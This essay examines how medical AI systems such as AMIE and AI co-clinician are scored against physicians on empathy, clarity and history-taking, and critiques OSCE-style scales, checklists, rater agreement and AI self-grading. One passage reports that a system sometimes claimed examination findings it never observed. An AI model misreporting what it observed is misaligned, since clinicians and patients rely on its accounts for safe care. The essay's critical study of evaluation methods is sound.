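# Judging medical AI by physicians' standards of clinical conduct: empathy, clarity and history-taking

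## What physicians are judged on in a consultation

Medical schools, examining boards and regulators judge physicians on their clinical conduct as well as on diagnosis and treatment. Clinical conduct means how a clinician behaves in a consultation, including what they ask, how they explain things and how they treat the patient. In recent years researchers have begun to score AI systems on the same criteria, and in several studies the AI has scored higher than physicians. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), for instance, a Google research system called AMIE outscored primary care physicians (PCPs, the general doctors who are a patient's first point of contact) on most scales for history-taking and communication, in typed consultations with actors playing patients. Whether such a system has met the standard required of physicians depends on what that standard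 includes.

These systems run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text to produce replies. Older medical chatbots followed a script in which designers wrote the questions in advance and the patient's answer selected the next one. An LLM composes each reply from the conversation so far, so it can follow up an unexpected remark or rephrase an explanation. It can also state something false in the same fluent tone. Some LLMs are general products such as ChatGPT, while others, such as AMIE, have had further training on medical dialogue. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed fifteen studies that compared LLM replies with clinicians' replies, and in thirteen of them raters found the AI's replies more empathic. All the comparisons used written text, and the raters were observers rather than the patients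 who had asked the questions.

### History-taking, empathy and clarity

To take a history, the physician asks when the trouble began, how it has changed, what else came with it, and what the patient fears it might be. The physician also asks about past illnesses, medicines, family and work, and about red flags, the symptoms or facts that signal possible serious illness. No fixed list of questions makes a good history. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, what counts as good varies with the clinical situation, the patient, the physician and the culture, and psychiatry or paediatrics may call for something different from general practice.

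*Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners* (Bishop, Becque and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable definition of empathy. The practitioner imagines being in the patient's place, acknowledges the patient's feelings, worries and expectations, and shows that they have understood. A rater with a transcript sees only the parts of this that the practitioner says aloud. A score for empathy, or rated empathy, is therefore distinct from both what the practitioner feels and what the patient gains.

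Clarity concerns what the physician tells the patient. In *Good medical practice*, the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses and regulates doctors in the UK, requires doctors to tell patients what they want or need to know in terms they can follow. The information must be clear, accurate and up to date, and doctors should check that the patient has understood it. The document also requires kindness, but notes that this does not mean agreeing to every request or withholding unwelcome information.

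In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old woman who rarely gets headaches tells her primary care physician that she has had one for two weeks. A physician who takes a good history lets her finish, then asks where it hurts, whether her scalp is sore when she combs her hair, whether her jaw aches when she chews, and whether her sight has changed. Her jaw does ache, and yesterday one eye went dim for a minute. These symptoms point to giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness, so the visit becomes urgent. A physician who takes a poor history asks only how bad the pain is and whether paracetamol helps, hears that it helps a little, and never learns that her sight dimmed.

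She also mentions that her sister died of a brain tumour. An empathic physician says the headache must remind her of that each time it returns, asks what worries her most, and waits for the answer. A less empathic one tells her not to worry and turns to the screen. A physician who explains things clearly tells her that an artery at the side of her head may be inflamed and that this can damage her sight, so she needs a blood test and steroid tablets today. The physician adds that she should go straight to the emergency department if her vision dims again, then asks her to say what she is going to do when she leaves. A less clear physician tells her that this is "query temporal arteritis", that she needs "inflammatory markers and prednisolone", and that she should "re-present if symptomatic".

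A physician can easily have some of these skills without the others. One could be warm about the sister, explain tension headaches clearly, and still send the woman home with a condition that will blind her. She would probably rate the consultation highly if asked that day.

### Examinations, appraisal and complaints

Physicians first meet these demands in examinations, commonly the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE). An OSCE often has eight to twelve stations. At each one, a patient actor, a person trained to play a patient in a scripted case, presents the same problem to every candidate. The candidate has a time limit and a task, such as taking a history or reaching a diagnosis. An examiner watches and scores the candidate on a mark sheet of fixed criteria. For the woman with the headache, the sheet might have a line for asking about the jaw, another for asking about vision,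 and a broader mark for how the candidate responded to her fear.

The OSCE's appeal is that it is fair. Everyone faces the same case and the same mark sheet, so a candidate cannot do well by getting an easy patient. But it differs somewhat from practice. Actors may describe symptoms in a more orderly way than patients do, and, as *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* acknowledges, living with a real disease might change how a person experiences the consultation. That matters more for judging whether the doctor put the patient at ease than whether the doctor was polite. AMIE's developers still used the OSCE as their model, and took some of their criteria from the mark sheets of PACES (Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills), a UK examination for physicians.

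Once in practice, UK doctors keep their licence through revalidation, a periodic re-approval. According to the GMC's *Guidance for doctors*, a "responsible officer" makes a recommendation to the regulator, usually every five years, on whether the doctor is up to date and fit to practise. Annual appraisals inform that recommendation. The GMC's *Guidance on supporting information for revalidation guide* lists six kinds of evidence that doctors must bring to these appraisals, including continuing professional development, significant events and feedback from patients.

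Doctors must seek that feedback through a formal exercise at least once in each cycle. The GMC used to require a structured questionnaire, but now also accepts structured interviews, focus groups, comment cards or an app. The GMC's *Why we reviewed our requirements* explains that it made the change because the samples were too small and unrepresentative, and some felt that the exercise had become box-ticking. The GMC's patient questionnaire, the GMCPQ, is part of this system, and AMIE's developers used it unaltered.

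Doctors must reflect on the answers to a patient questionnaire of this kind at appraisal and, where appropriate, act on them, but the questionnaire is not a test in the way an OSCE is. MDDUS's *GMC updates revalidation guidance to address concerns* (2018) reported the GMC's emphasis that appraisal and revalidation are not "pass or fail" exercises. Doctors who do not comply can still be sanctioned. An earlier edition of the rules, the GMC's *Guidance on supporting information for appraisal and revalidation*, warned doctors that failing to follow them could put their licence at risk.

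Patients also judge doctors through complaints. NHS England counted 256,777 written complaints in 2024–25, 6.1% more than the year before. In hospital and community services, the most common subject was communications, at 17.6%. In general practice, Pulse Today reported, clinical treatment came first at 15.0%, followed by communications at 13.4% and staff attitude, behaviour and values at 12.4%. The last two categories, which concern explanation and manner, together drew more complaints than treatment. The counts cover whole organisations, including receptionists, so they are only a rough guide to complaints about physicians.

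The GMC requires doctors to respond to complaints promptly, fully and honestly. If the patient has suffered harm, the doctor should put matters right where possible, apologise, explain what happened and what is likely to follow, and report the incident so that others can learn from it. In serious cases a tribunal can suspend doctors or strike them off the register.

### Does communication change what happens to patients?

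Regulators could require kindness and plain speech for their own sake, but the case for training and examining these skills also rests on the claim that how physicians communicate affects patients' pain, anxiety, satisfaction and adherence to the agreed treatment. The evidence tends to support this claim, though less firmly than the rules might suggest.

*Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) pooled seven randomised trials, including trials on pain and anxiety, that compared patients of practitioners trained to be more empathic with patients of untrained ones. The standardised mean difference was −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to −0.03. This is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread of scores, which allows comparison across different scales. Here a negative value means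 an improvement, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, a later analysis of the same trials, shows that three dealt with chronic pain and one each with anxiety, irritable bowel syndrome, distress in people with cancer, and patient satisfaction after a primary care visit. In the 2018 review, positive messages, in which the practitioner encourages the patient to expect benefit, had a larger effect of −0.43 on psychological outcomes, mostly pain, across eighteen trials.

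Individual trials have had mixed results. In one cited by *How empathic is your healthcare practitioner?*, training 180 GPs reduced their osteoarthritis patients' pain by one point on a ten-point scale. Bishop and colleagues randomised 53 general practices in England and Wales, with 1,682 patients, to either a short online course in empathy and realistic optimism or usual care. Over six months, the two groups did not differ significantly in patients' pain scores (a difference of 0.06 points, 97.5% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.31) or "enablement", roughly their sense of being able to cope with their health. The trained practitioners did become more confident that they could convey empathy, and remained so 34 weeks later.

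The core of that course took less than an hour, so the result may reflect a weak course rather than a weak effect of empathy. But the result fits a wider pattern. *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, a review from September 2026, found that training improves clinicians' self-reports and their performance in standardised tests more consistently than it improves patients' experience. This weakens the case for using OSCE marks to predict what patients will notice.

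*The Effect of Practitioner Empathy on Patient Satisfaction* (Keshtkar, Madigan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed fourteen trials with 1,986 patients. All the trials pointed towards empathy raising satisfaction, but they were too poorly reported to give a firm overall figure, and all raised at least some concern about bias. Surveys produce much larger figures. In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* (2026), patients whose ratings of their GP's empathy were in the top third had about 36 times the odds of being satisfied with a face-to-face visit as those in the bottom third. But the same patients rated both empathy and satisfaction, and patients who like their doctor tend to rate everything highly.

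The gap between surveys and trials matters most for adherence. A 2009 meta-analysis by Zolnierek and DiMatteo found that the risk of non-adherence was 19% higher among patients whose physicians communicated poorly. *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners' communication and patient adherence to treatment* (Keshtkar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) covers research published since 2014. Eight surveys gave a pooled correlation of 0.35 between better communication and better adherence. Six randomised trials, with 733 patients in total, gave a standardised mean difference of 0.42. The confidence interval, −0.08 to 0.93, is compatible with both no effect and a large one, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the trial evidence as very low. Four of the trials tested pharmacists and one tested nurses. The only trial of physicians had 44 patients and found no significant difference.

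The result is more favourable for communication at hospital discharge. Across the fifteen trials pooled in *Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission* (2021), patients who received a communication intervention were 24% more likely to be following their treatment a month later. Nine of the trials had a high risk of bias, and the spread of results suggested that some unfavourable trials had not been published.

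This evidence suggests that empathy slightly reduces pain and anxiety and probably improves satisfaction, but it has not been shown to improve adherence. These results can't be used to calculate how much an AI would help patients. Howcroft and colleagues found a pooled lead in rated empathy of 0.87 for ChatGPT, almost five times the 0.18 from the trials of empathic practitioners, but the two figures aren't comparable because the first measures observers' opinions of text and the second measures how patients fared.

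### Three meanings of "the same standard"

A claim that an AI meets physicians' standard can mean that it has taken the same test as physicians, with the same patient actors, cases and marking sheet. Studies so far mainly address this meaning, but they adapt the test to suit the AI. The OSCE for AMIE used typed text, which removed non-verbal signs and, as *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* acknowledges, may have put the physicians under unfamiliar constraints.

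The claim can also mean that the AI has reached the same pass mark. An examining board sets that mark, and even the top-scoring candidate can fall short of it. A comparative study typically reports the difference between the AI's scores and those of a group of physicians, who may be performing below their usual standard in an unfamiliar medium. A high average can also hide the occasional consultation in which the AI fails to ask about the eye. The idea of a pass mark hardly applies to the patient questionnaires, since doctors don't pass revalidation by reaching a set score.

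Finally, it can mean the same accountability for what happens to the patient. The physician who sent the woman home with paracetamol has to respond to her complaint, explain and apologise, and could lose the right to practise. OSCE examiners do not mark this because they can take it for granted, since every candidate either holds a licence or is training for one. A chatbot has no licence. If a patient loses her sight because of its advice, the company that built it, the clinic that offered it or the doctor who was supervising it has to explain and apologise, and comparing scores cannot determine which of them is responsible.

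## Choosing the scales and the raters

Anyone who compares an AI with physicians has to choose what to score and who will score it, and either choice can change the result. A scale may record the rater's overall impression of the doctor's empathy, or it may list the questions that a particular patient's symptoms called for. The rater may be a physician reading a transcript, the actor who played the patient, a member of the public, a patient with a real complaint, or another AI model.

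### General scales from examinations and appraisal

A general scale can be used to rate any consultation, whatever is wrong with the patient. Many of the general scales in AI studies come from PACES, an examination run by the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians. The Federation says that each candidate goes through eight encounters and must show seven skills, and that ten examiners take part in total. The examiners work in pairs. They agree the standard for each case beforehand and then mark without conferring. According to Pastest, a company that sells revision courses, examiners give 0 for unsatisfactory, 1 for borderline and 2 for satisfactory, and the pass mark is 126 out of 168.

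One of the seven skills in PACES, which is part of the MRCP(UK) diploma, is managing patients' concerns. The marksheet groups several behaviours under this single heading. It describes a good candidate as one who draws out the patient's questions, addresses them empathetically, listens actively and confirms that the patient has understood, and a poor candidate as one who overlooks the questions, listens badly or lacks empathy.

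AI studies have split that heading into separate scales. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested AI co-clinician, a Google DeepMind research system that consults by live audio and video, on an adaptation called TelePACES. It has separate five-point scales for addressing the patient's concerns, confirming the patient's understanding and showing empathy. The empathy scale runs from 1, "not at all empathic", to 5, "extremely empathic". On the scale for explaining clearly, 1 means that the doctor uses jargon and 5 means that the doctor explains clearly. The points in between have no description, so each rater has to decide what a 2, 3 or 4 means.

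Splitting the heading lets researchers report empathy separately, but the adapted scales omit a step in which PACES examiners agree on what each case requires. Before marking anyone, the examiners use a calibration sheet from the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians to apply the general headings to the case. They decide what a satisfactory candidate must identify in the scenario and how the candidate should respond to the patient's concerns. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, AMIE's developers instead wrote rating instructions with examples from one sample dialogue. They revised the instructions until clinicians in the US, India and the UK were rating in similar ways.

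According to the same supplement, the team drew 58 scales from PACES and two other instruments. One was Patient-Centred Communication Best Practice (PCCBP), a set of criteria based on a review of the medical interview. PCCBP divides the doctor's task into six functions, which are fostering the relationship, gathering information, providing information, making decisions, helping patients to manage their illness and treatment, and responding to emotions. The developers turned each function into a five-point scale for clinical evaluators, the physicians who score a consultation without taking part in it, and gave them the published list of behaviours that count as evidence. Patient actors rated only the relationship, but in more detail, with separate items such as whether the doctor used appropriate language or showed interest in them as a person. Some items apply to few consultations. For example,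 the item on acknowledging mistakes applies only if the doctor has made a mistake and someone has pointed it out, so it could be compared in 46 of 159 pairs of consultations.

The remaining instrument was the GMCPQ, the GMC's questionnaire for patients. NHS Education for Scotland's *Patient questionnaire* has patients rate the doctor from poor to very good on politeness, putting them at ease, listening, assessing their condition, explaining the condition and treatment, involving them in decisions, and providing or arranging treatment. Patients are the best judges of whether the doctor put them at ease, but they can judge the assessment of their condition only by how thorough it seemed.

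With the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, patients rate a practitioner on ten behaviours, including fully understanding their concerns, being interested in them as a whole person and letting them tell their story (summarised in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, 2025). This gives more detail than one question about how empathic the doctor was. But the items assume that the rater was the patient and knows, for example, whether the doctor let them finish their story. Someone reading a single reply on a screen would have to guess at most of the answers.

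### Case checklists

A case checklist sets out what a good clinician should ask, do or say in a particular case. Shah and colleagues had physicians at two American academic medical centres write one for each of twenty scenarios. A rater had to be able to verify each item from the recording, and the item had to be important enough that omitting it could plausibly change the assessment, urgency or treatment. Items also had to allow for different acceptable styles. Raters scored each item 0, 1 or 2 using written anchors, which are short descriptions of what earns each score. For red flags, a doctor scores 0 for failing to ask about them, 1 for asking about some but not all of the key ones, and 2 for systematically ruling out all the critical ones.

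In one scenario, a 32-year-old construction worker complains of pain in his upper back, but he has torn a tendon in his shoulder. The doctor earns points on a fourteen-item checklist for working out whether the pain comes from the spine or the shoulder, guiding the patient through a test of shoulder strength on camera, and ruling out a heart attack. Five items concern the physical examination, and only one concerns communication, which is explaining the injury and how long recovery will take. Shah and colleagues added up the items to get the total, so a doctor who explained nothing in this case would lose at most a fourteenth of the points.

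Whoever writes the checklist decides how much each item counts. According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors who write checklists often disagree about what to include and how to weight it, particularly for physical examinations. Anchors can also leave a rater unsure which score to give. To earn a 2 for communication in the co-clinician study, a doctor had to explain clearly in lay terms, validate the patient's concerns and use an empathetic tone. The anchors don't specify a score for a doctor who explains clearly but ignores the patient's fear.

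OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria, which 262 physicians helped to write. A reply earns points for including things a good reply should contain and loses points for including things it should not. An LLM decides which criteria the reply meets. The system under test writes only the next reply in a supplied conversation, so a high score does not show that it could take a history from beginning to end.

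### One exchange, scored both ways

The woman with the two-week headache can show how far the two kinds of scale diverge. Suppose she mentions the pain and her sister's brain tumour. The doctor tells her anyone would be frightened after losing a sister that way, and asks where it hurts and whether it is getting worse. She says it hurts at her right temple and is about the same. The doctor explains in plain words that tight muscles cause most headaches, suggests paracetamol and rest, asks her to repeat the plan, and invites her to come back in a fortnight. The scores below are one plausible marking, using a checklist invented for this case.

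| Kind of scale | Item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General scale | Empathy | 5 out of 5 |
| General scale | Addressing her concerns | 5 out of 5 |
| General scale | Explaining clearly | 5 out of 5 |
| Case checklist | Explores the site, onset and course of the pain | 1 out of 2 |
| Case checklist | Asks about scalp tenderness and jaw pain | 0 out of 2 |
| Case checklist | Asks about changes in her sight | 0 out of 2 |
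| Case checklist | Explains the plan clearly and responds to her fear | 2 out of 2 |
| Case checklist | Arranges a blood test and steroids the same day | 0 out of 2 |
| Case checklist | Recognises that the problem is urgent | 0 out of 2 |

The doctor gets 15 out of 15 on the general scales and 3 out of 12 on the checklist. A physician rater who knew the diagnosis and also rated differential diagnosis and management on the general scales would narrow the gap, because the doctor would score badly on both. The gap is widest when the general scales cover only the doctor's manner, or when the rater doesn't know what the doctor failed to ask.

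A checklist can mislead in the other direction. A doctor who read out every question in a flat voice and talked over the patient when she mentioned her sister might score 11. An experienced doctor might ask about the patient's jaw first, recognise the disease at once and send her for treatment, but lose a point for never asking when the pain began.

### Evidence from medical education

Medical educators have argued for decades about whether checklists penalise expertise in this way. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents on simulated operations at eight fifteen-minute stations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then a general scale, while a second used only the general scale. The general scales ranked residents more consistently across stations, with Cronbach's alphas (1 is perfect consistency) of 0.89 and 0.85, compared with 0.79 for the checklist.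 They also tracked experience better. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in residents' level of training, and adding the general scale raised this to 71%.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, extended the criticism to psychiatry. Wood and Pugh (2019) later objected that a general doctrine had developed mainly from that study, which used two psychiatry stations. They compared checklists with general rating scales at 27 stations, with internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Scores rose with training equally on both at thirteen stations, and rose on the general scale but not the checklist at only one.

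Still, a checklist can be a poor instrument. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compares three ways of marking emergency skills, of which the checklist was the least reliable. In 144 assessments, the checklist's correlation with an overall rating of performance was only 0.19, compared with 0.85 for a nine-item competency scale. These results don't favour one method in every setting, and they concern expert raters. The surgeons in the study by Regehr and colleagues were watching procedures they perform themselves, so their success with general scales is weak evidence of how a lay rater would do with a question about empathy.

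Another objection is that a scale that works on people may not mean the same thing when the candidate is an AI. According to *What counts as validity evidence* (2014), the current standard for validating an assessment calls for five kinds of evidence: its content, how raters and candidates respond to it, its internal structure, its relations with other variables, and its consequences. Content carries over to AI fairly easily, since asking about red flags is good practice for any clinician. Relations with other variables are harder to carry over, because surgical residents' scores rose with their years of training, and an LLM has no equivalent years to compare.

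Internal structure is the greatest difficulty. An examiner who sees a candidate handle one part of a case well can reasonably expect the rest to be sound, because in people the skills tend to go together. Shah and colleagues found that this link was weaker for their AI system, AI co-clinician. It stayed articulate and professional even when it left out questions the case required, whereas the physicians' fluency rose and fell with their confidence about the condition. Shah and colleagues cite the 1998 study and accept that general scales may suit human candidates, but argue that relying on them too heavily could hide critical safety failures in an AI.

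The objection is persuasive where a rater infers competence from manner, but less so where the scale records only what the rater can observe. If patient actors say that a system was polite, then it was polite to them, whatever produced the politeness. The objection also applies to checklists, because their writers draw on experience of how human doctors go wrong. When the co-clinician team reviewed the recordings, they found that the system sometimes reported examination findings it had never observed, an error that few people writing a checklist for medical students would think to include.

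### What each rater can know

Clinical evaluators are best placed to judge whether the doctor asked the right questions. The AMIE study used 33 specialists for this, assigning three to each case and taking the median of their scores. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that they had the full scenario and the correct diagnosis. That helps a rater notice omissions, though it may also make the right question look more obvious than it was at the time. Evaluators cannot know how the consultation felt. They also weren't fully blind to who was speaking, because AMIE's replies were significantly longer than the physicians' and noticeably different in style. The developers suggest that length and structure may have contributed to AMIE's higher empathy ratings by giving the impression that more time had gone into the reply.

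Patient actors know how the conversation felt, although they were not ill. They also know the script, so they can tell when a doctor never asked for a fact they were holding back. But they are not ordinary members of the public. AMIE's actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, although its developers described them as giving a lay perspective. In the co-clinician study, ten internal medicine residents played the patients and filled in the checklists and the general scales. They didn't know which AI system they were talking to, but they knew when they were talking to a human physician. Someone who expects a person to be warmer than a machine could give the physician higher marks for warmth.

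Lay readers are cheap to recruit and can show how a reply strikes someone without medical training. *Empathy AI in healthcare* had thirty of them score replies to nine scenarios for compassion, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scenarios ranged from breaking bad news to a patient to dealing with criticism at work. Replies from the 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Claude averaged 4.1, while those from health professionals averaged 2.6. Longer replies usually scored higher, and the professionals had been told to aim for four to eight sentences. Lay readers can recognise comforting words, but they can't tell whether the comfort was medically justified or whether the person in the scenario would have wanted it.

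Only patients with real complaints know what worried them and whether the doctor dealt with it. Shah and colleagues report that in a later clinical trial of AMIE, patients rated its empathy considerably lower than patient actors had, and they warn that their own communication scores may be inflated for the same reason. But patients can't notice that a doctor left out a question if they didn't know it should be asked. The woman sent home with paracetamol wouldn't know that something had gone wrong until she lost her sight, and patients fill in most questionnaires long before that kind of harm appears.

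LLMs can grade thousands of conversations at little cost and without fatigue. They suit narrow criteria, such as whether a reply told the patient to go to hospital. They have only the text to go on, so, like human readers, they miss a patient's grimace if the transcript omits it. A grading model may also share the weaknesses of the system it grades, especially if both come from the same developer. Its grades therefore need checking against those of human raters who agree with one another well enough to serve as a benchmark.

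### How far raters agree

Inter-rater reliability is how much raters agree when they score the same thing. For AI co-clinician, Shah and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau-b, which compares how two raters rank the candidates and ignores the exact scores. Suppose one rater ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Of the three possible pairs, the raters agree on two, that A beats B and that A beats C, and disagree on B and C. Here tau-b is the two agreements minus the one disagreement, divided by the three pairs, which gives one third. Tau-b is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and 0 when the agreements and disagreements cancel out.

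The "b" refers to an adjustment for ties, which are common on a five-point scale:

tau-b = (agreements − disagreements) / √(pairs that rater 1 separates × pairs that rater 2 separates)

If the second rater had put A first and tied B with C, the raters would agree on two pairs and disagree on none. The first rater separates three pairs and the second would separate two, so tau-b would be 2/√6, or about 0.82.

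In ten of the twenty scenarios, a second actor repeated the case with every system. The researchers then compared how the two actors ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime (OpenAI's voice model). Some of the results follow.

| Scale | What the actors rated | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Case checklist | All items together | 0.915 |
| Case checklist | History-taking | 0.878 |
| Case checklist | Red flags | 0.713 |
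| Case checklist | Communication and counselling | 0.609 |
| Case checklist | Triage (how urgently the patient needs care, and where) | 0.545 |
| General scale | Eliciting the family history | 0.862 |
| General scale | Eliciting the past medical history | 0.728 |
| General scale | Explaining accurately | 0.657 |
| General scale | Empathy | 0.438 |
| General scale | Explaining clearly | 0.144 |
| General scale | Addressing the patient's concerns | −0.063 |

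Raters generally agreed more on checklists, but the general scale for family history had higher agreement than nearly all of them. Two people can usually settle from memory whether a doctor asked about the patient's relatives, but the clarity of an explanation depends on the listener, and the written description of a 5 for clarity adds almost nothing to the word "clear". Agreement was low on the qualities for which AI systems have received the most praise.

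However, they rest on only thirty pairwise comparisons per item, from ten scenarios with three candidates each. If the researchers averaged tau-b across the scenarios and there were no ties, reversing one pair would change the figure by about 0.07, so the result for addressing concerns can't be distinguished from zero. The published table gives no confidence intervals. High values also call for some caution, because raters agree more easily on a ranking when the candidates are far apart, and GPT-Realtime was well behind the others on the checklists.

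Each of the two actors also rated only their own encounter, so a disagreement about clarity might mean that they had different standards, or that the AI had explained itself well to one and badly to the other. Tau-b cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would have several people score the same recording, and Shah and colleagues recommend using multiple reviewers in future.

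The AMIE study did have several raters for each conversation, and its agreement figures look far better. The three specialists on each case scored the same pair of transcripts, one from AMIE and one from a physician. Section SI.7 of the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* gives agreement of 0.89 for empathy, for explaining clearly and for addressing concerns. Agreement was above 0.6, which the developers class as substantial or better, on 31 of 32 scales. The exception was eliciting the medication history, at 0.51.

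These numbers measure agreement on a much easier question, whether AMIE did at least as well as the physician. The developers reduced each specialist's scores to a yes or no on that question, then calculated Randolph's kappa, which for two possible answers is twice the proportion of agreement minus one. A kappa of 0.89 therefore means that two specialists gave the same answer about 94% of the time. They would count as agreeing even if, for empathy, one gave AMIE a 5 and the physician a 4 while the other gave both a 2.

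Randolph's kappa also assumes that raters answering at random would agree half the time, however uneven the split between yes and no. Suppose that each specialist said yes in 95% of cases, and that the few noes fell on cases picked at random. Two such specialists would agree 90.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.81, even though they agreed no more than chance would predict about which cases AMIE had handled worse. The developers chose this statistic because noes were rare, which is a fair reason, since some common alternatives give misleadingly low values when nearly all the answers are the same. The figures are good evidence that the specialists agreed overall on how AMIE compared with the physicians, but weak evidence that specialists agree on how empathic a given consultation was.

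### Checking an automated grader

AMIE's developers also had AMIE grade conversations, using four PACES scales that both the specialists and the patient actors had used. They first gave AMIE several dialogues with the human ratings and had it write out the good and bad points that would explain each rating. They then showed it five of these explained examples, one for each point on the scale, and had it rate a new dialogue in the same way. This worked better than giving it the rating scale alone, or the examples without explanations.

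To check the results, the developers tested whether AMIE's scores put each of the 159 pairs of consultations in the same order as the specialists' median score, counting ties as a possible result. By this measure, AMIE was about as accurate as the individual specialists. The comparison somewhat favored the specialists, because each one's own score helped to set the median.

That is a respectable result for an automated grader, but the four scales cover little of what a clinical evaluator does. They were the ones that patient actors could also fill in, and they concern the patient's worries, understanding and welfare, and the doctor's empathy. None dealt with history-taking or the accuracy of an explanation. To grade diagnoses, the team used a different model, Med-PaLM 2, for the simpler task of deciding whether a proposed diagnosis matched the correct one.

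The developers then used the grader on 1,142 simulated dialogues from AMIE's training, comparing versions from before and after a round of criticism and revision. The revised versions scored higher on all four scales. AMIE had played both the patient and the doctor, written the criticism, made the revisions and graded the results. A bias toward its own style could have raised the scores at every stage, and the check against specialists might not have caught it, because that check used conversations with human actors.

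## Comparing AI and physicians over typed chat

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in Nature in April 2025, found that AMIE outscored primary care physicians over typed chat. The system is now old. Google built it on PaLM 2, a 2023 language model, and later versions of AMIE use newer models. The study still matters because researchers have reused its design several times, so its strengths and weaknesses carry over to later results.

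### How the study worked

Two OSCE laboratories affiliated with medical schools, one in Canada and one in India, supplied the actors and most of the cases. The developers gave them general guidance, such as favouring conditions a doctor could reasonably handle by text, but let them choose the conditions so that nobody could tune AMIE to the test. Of the 159 scenarios, 75 came from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from sample material for the UK's PACES examination. They covered heart, lung, digestive and neurological disease, general internal medicine, and urology, obstetrics and gynaecology. The researchers left out paediatrics and psychiatry. Two of the Canadian cases were giant cell arteritis, the disease that the woman with the two-week headache had.

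Ten of the physicians worked in Canada and ten in India. They had 3 to 25 years of experience after residency, with a median of 7. Each country also had ten actors.

For each scenario, one actor held two typed consultations in random order, one with AMIE and one with a physician in the same country. Nobody told the actor which was which. The researchers told both AMIE and the physicians not to reveal who they were or whether they were human. The actor had to end each conversation within 20 minutes. The actor then rated the consultation, while AMIE or the physician filled in a form. On it they ranked three to ten possible diagnoses, recommended tests, treatment and follow-up, and indicated whether the patient should be seen by video or in person.

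Three specialists then scored both consultations from the transcripts and forms, again in random order and without being told which was AMIE's. The researchers drew these specialists from the pool of 33 and matched them to the case, so Canadian lung specialists scored the Canadian lung cases.

Since the same actor played the same case twice, AMIE couldn't do better by getting easier patients. The order was random, so neither side regularly benefited from an actor who had already played the case.

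### Where AMIE scored higher

The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of 32 scales, and the patient actors did so on 25 of 26. The specialists' two exceptions were among their ten scales for diagnosis and management, so AMIE led on all their scales for history-taking, explanation, empathy and dealing with the patient's concerns.

The two exceptions were whether the doctor made the right decision about sending the patient for a video or in-person assessment, and the absence of confabulation, meaning statements that were false or referred to things nobody had said in the conversation. The actors' only exception was acknowledging mistakes, which was relevant in few consultations.

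The paper describes AMIE as "non-inferior" on these three scales. In a clinical trial, that term usually means that the researchers decided in advance how large a deficit they would accept, then showed that the true deficit was smaller. Here they tested for a difference and didn't find one. A test can miss a real difference when the measure is too coarse, and all three scales were yes-or-no questions. The result doesn't establish that AMIE was as good as the physicians at deciding who needed to be seen or at not making things up, and mistakes of either kind could harm a patient more than a lack of warmth.

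Counting the scales on which AMIE did better also doesn't show how large its lead was. Some figures are available for an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), which had 149 scenarios. According to *Human-Computer Interaction*, a review that tabulates its results, raters gave AMIE the most favourable rating for clarity in 60% of consultations and the physicians in 18%. The figures for responding to emotions were 30% and 5%. The gap was small for using appropriate language, where 98% of AMIE's consultations and 90% of the physicians' got a favourable rating.

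In that earlier version, AMIE led on 28 of the specialists' 32 scales and 24 of the actors' 26. Before the final version, the researchers added ten scenarios and had three specialists rate each case instead of one. More data makes it easier to detect small differences, so an AI can win on more scales without getting any better.

### One patient, two consultations

The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* prints both consultations for one simulated patient, a 45-year-old woman whose chest pain two hours earlier was probably angina or a heart attack.

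The physician asked about nausea, breathlessness, palpitations, diabetes, cholesterol and smoking, and whether exertion made the pain worse. AMIE asked what the pain felt like, then about past illnesses, family history, smoking and alcohol, but never about breathlessness or whether walking brought the pain on. Both learned that the patient smoked and that her father had had a heart attack in his fifties. Only the physician learned that one of her brothers had high cholesterol. Only AMIE learned that she had gallstones, which mattered because biliary disease was one of the plausible alternatives.

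The consultations differed more in how they ended. The physician told her the problem needed to be escalated, but to go to an emergency room if the pain came back. AMIE told her to be seen in person immediately, explained that the pain could be angina or acid reflux, described the heart tracing and blood tests she would probably have, and acknowledged that this was worrying. Both had ranked a heart problem first among the possible diagnoses.

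In this case AMIE explained things better, and its advice was safer and kinder. The physician asked about more of the associated symptoms. The developers chose the example, so it isn't evidence of how often consultations went this way. It is also unclear from the transcript whether the physician finished so abruptly because of the time limit, having to type, or personal habit.

### Physicians at a keyboard

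Few physicians take a full history by live text chat. They are more used to consulting by telephone or video, and they tend to use written messages for repeat prescriptions or test results, which don't need an immediate reply. The physicians in the study had two pilot sessions to get used to the interface, but no formal training. Google had trained AMIE on thousands of simulated typed consultations, with feedback from an AI critic. The researchers acknowledge that the physicians might have performed differently after formal training.

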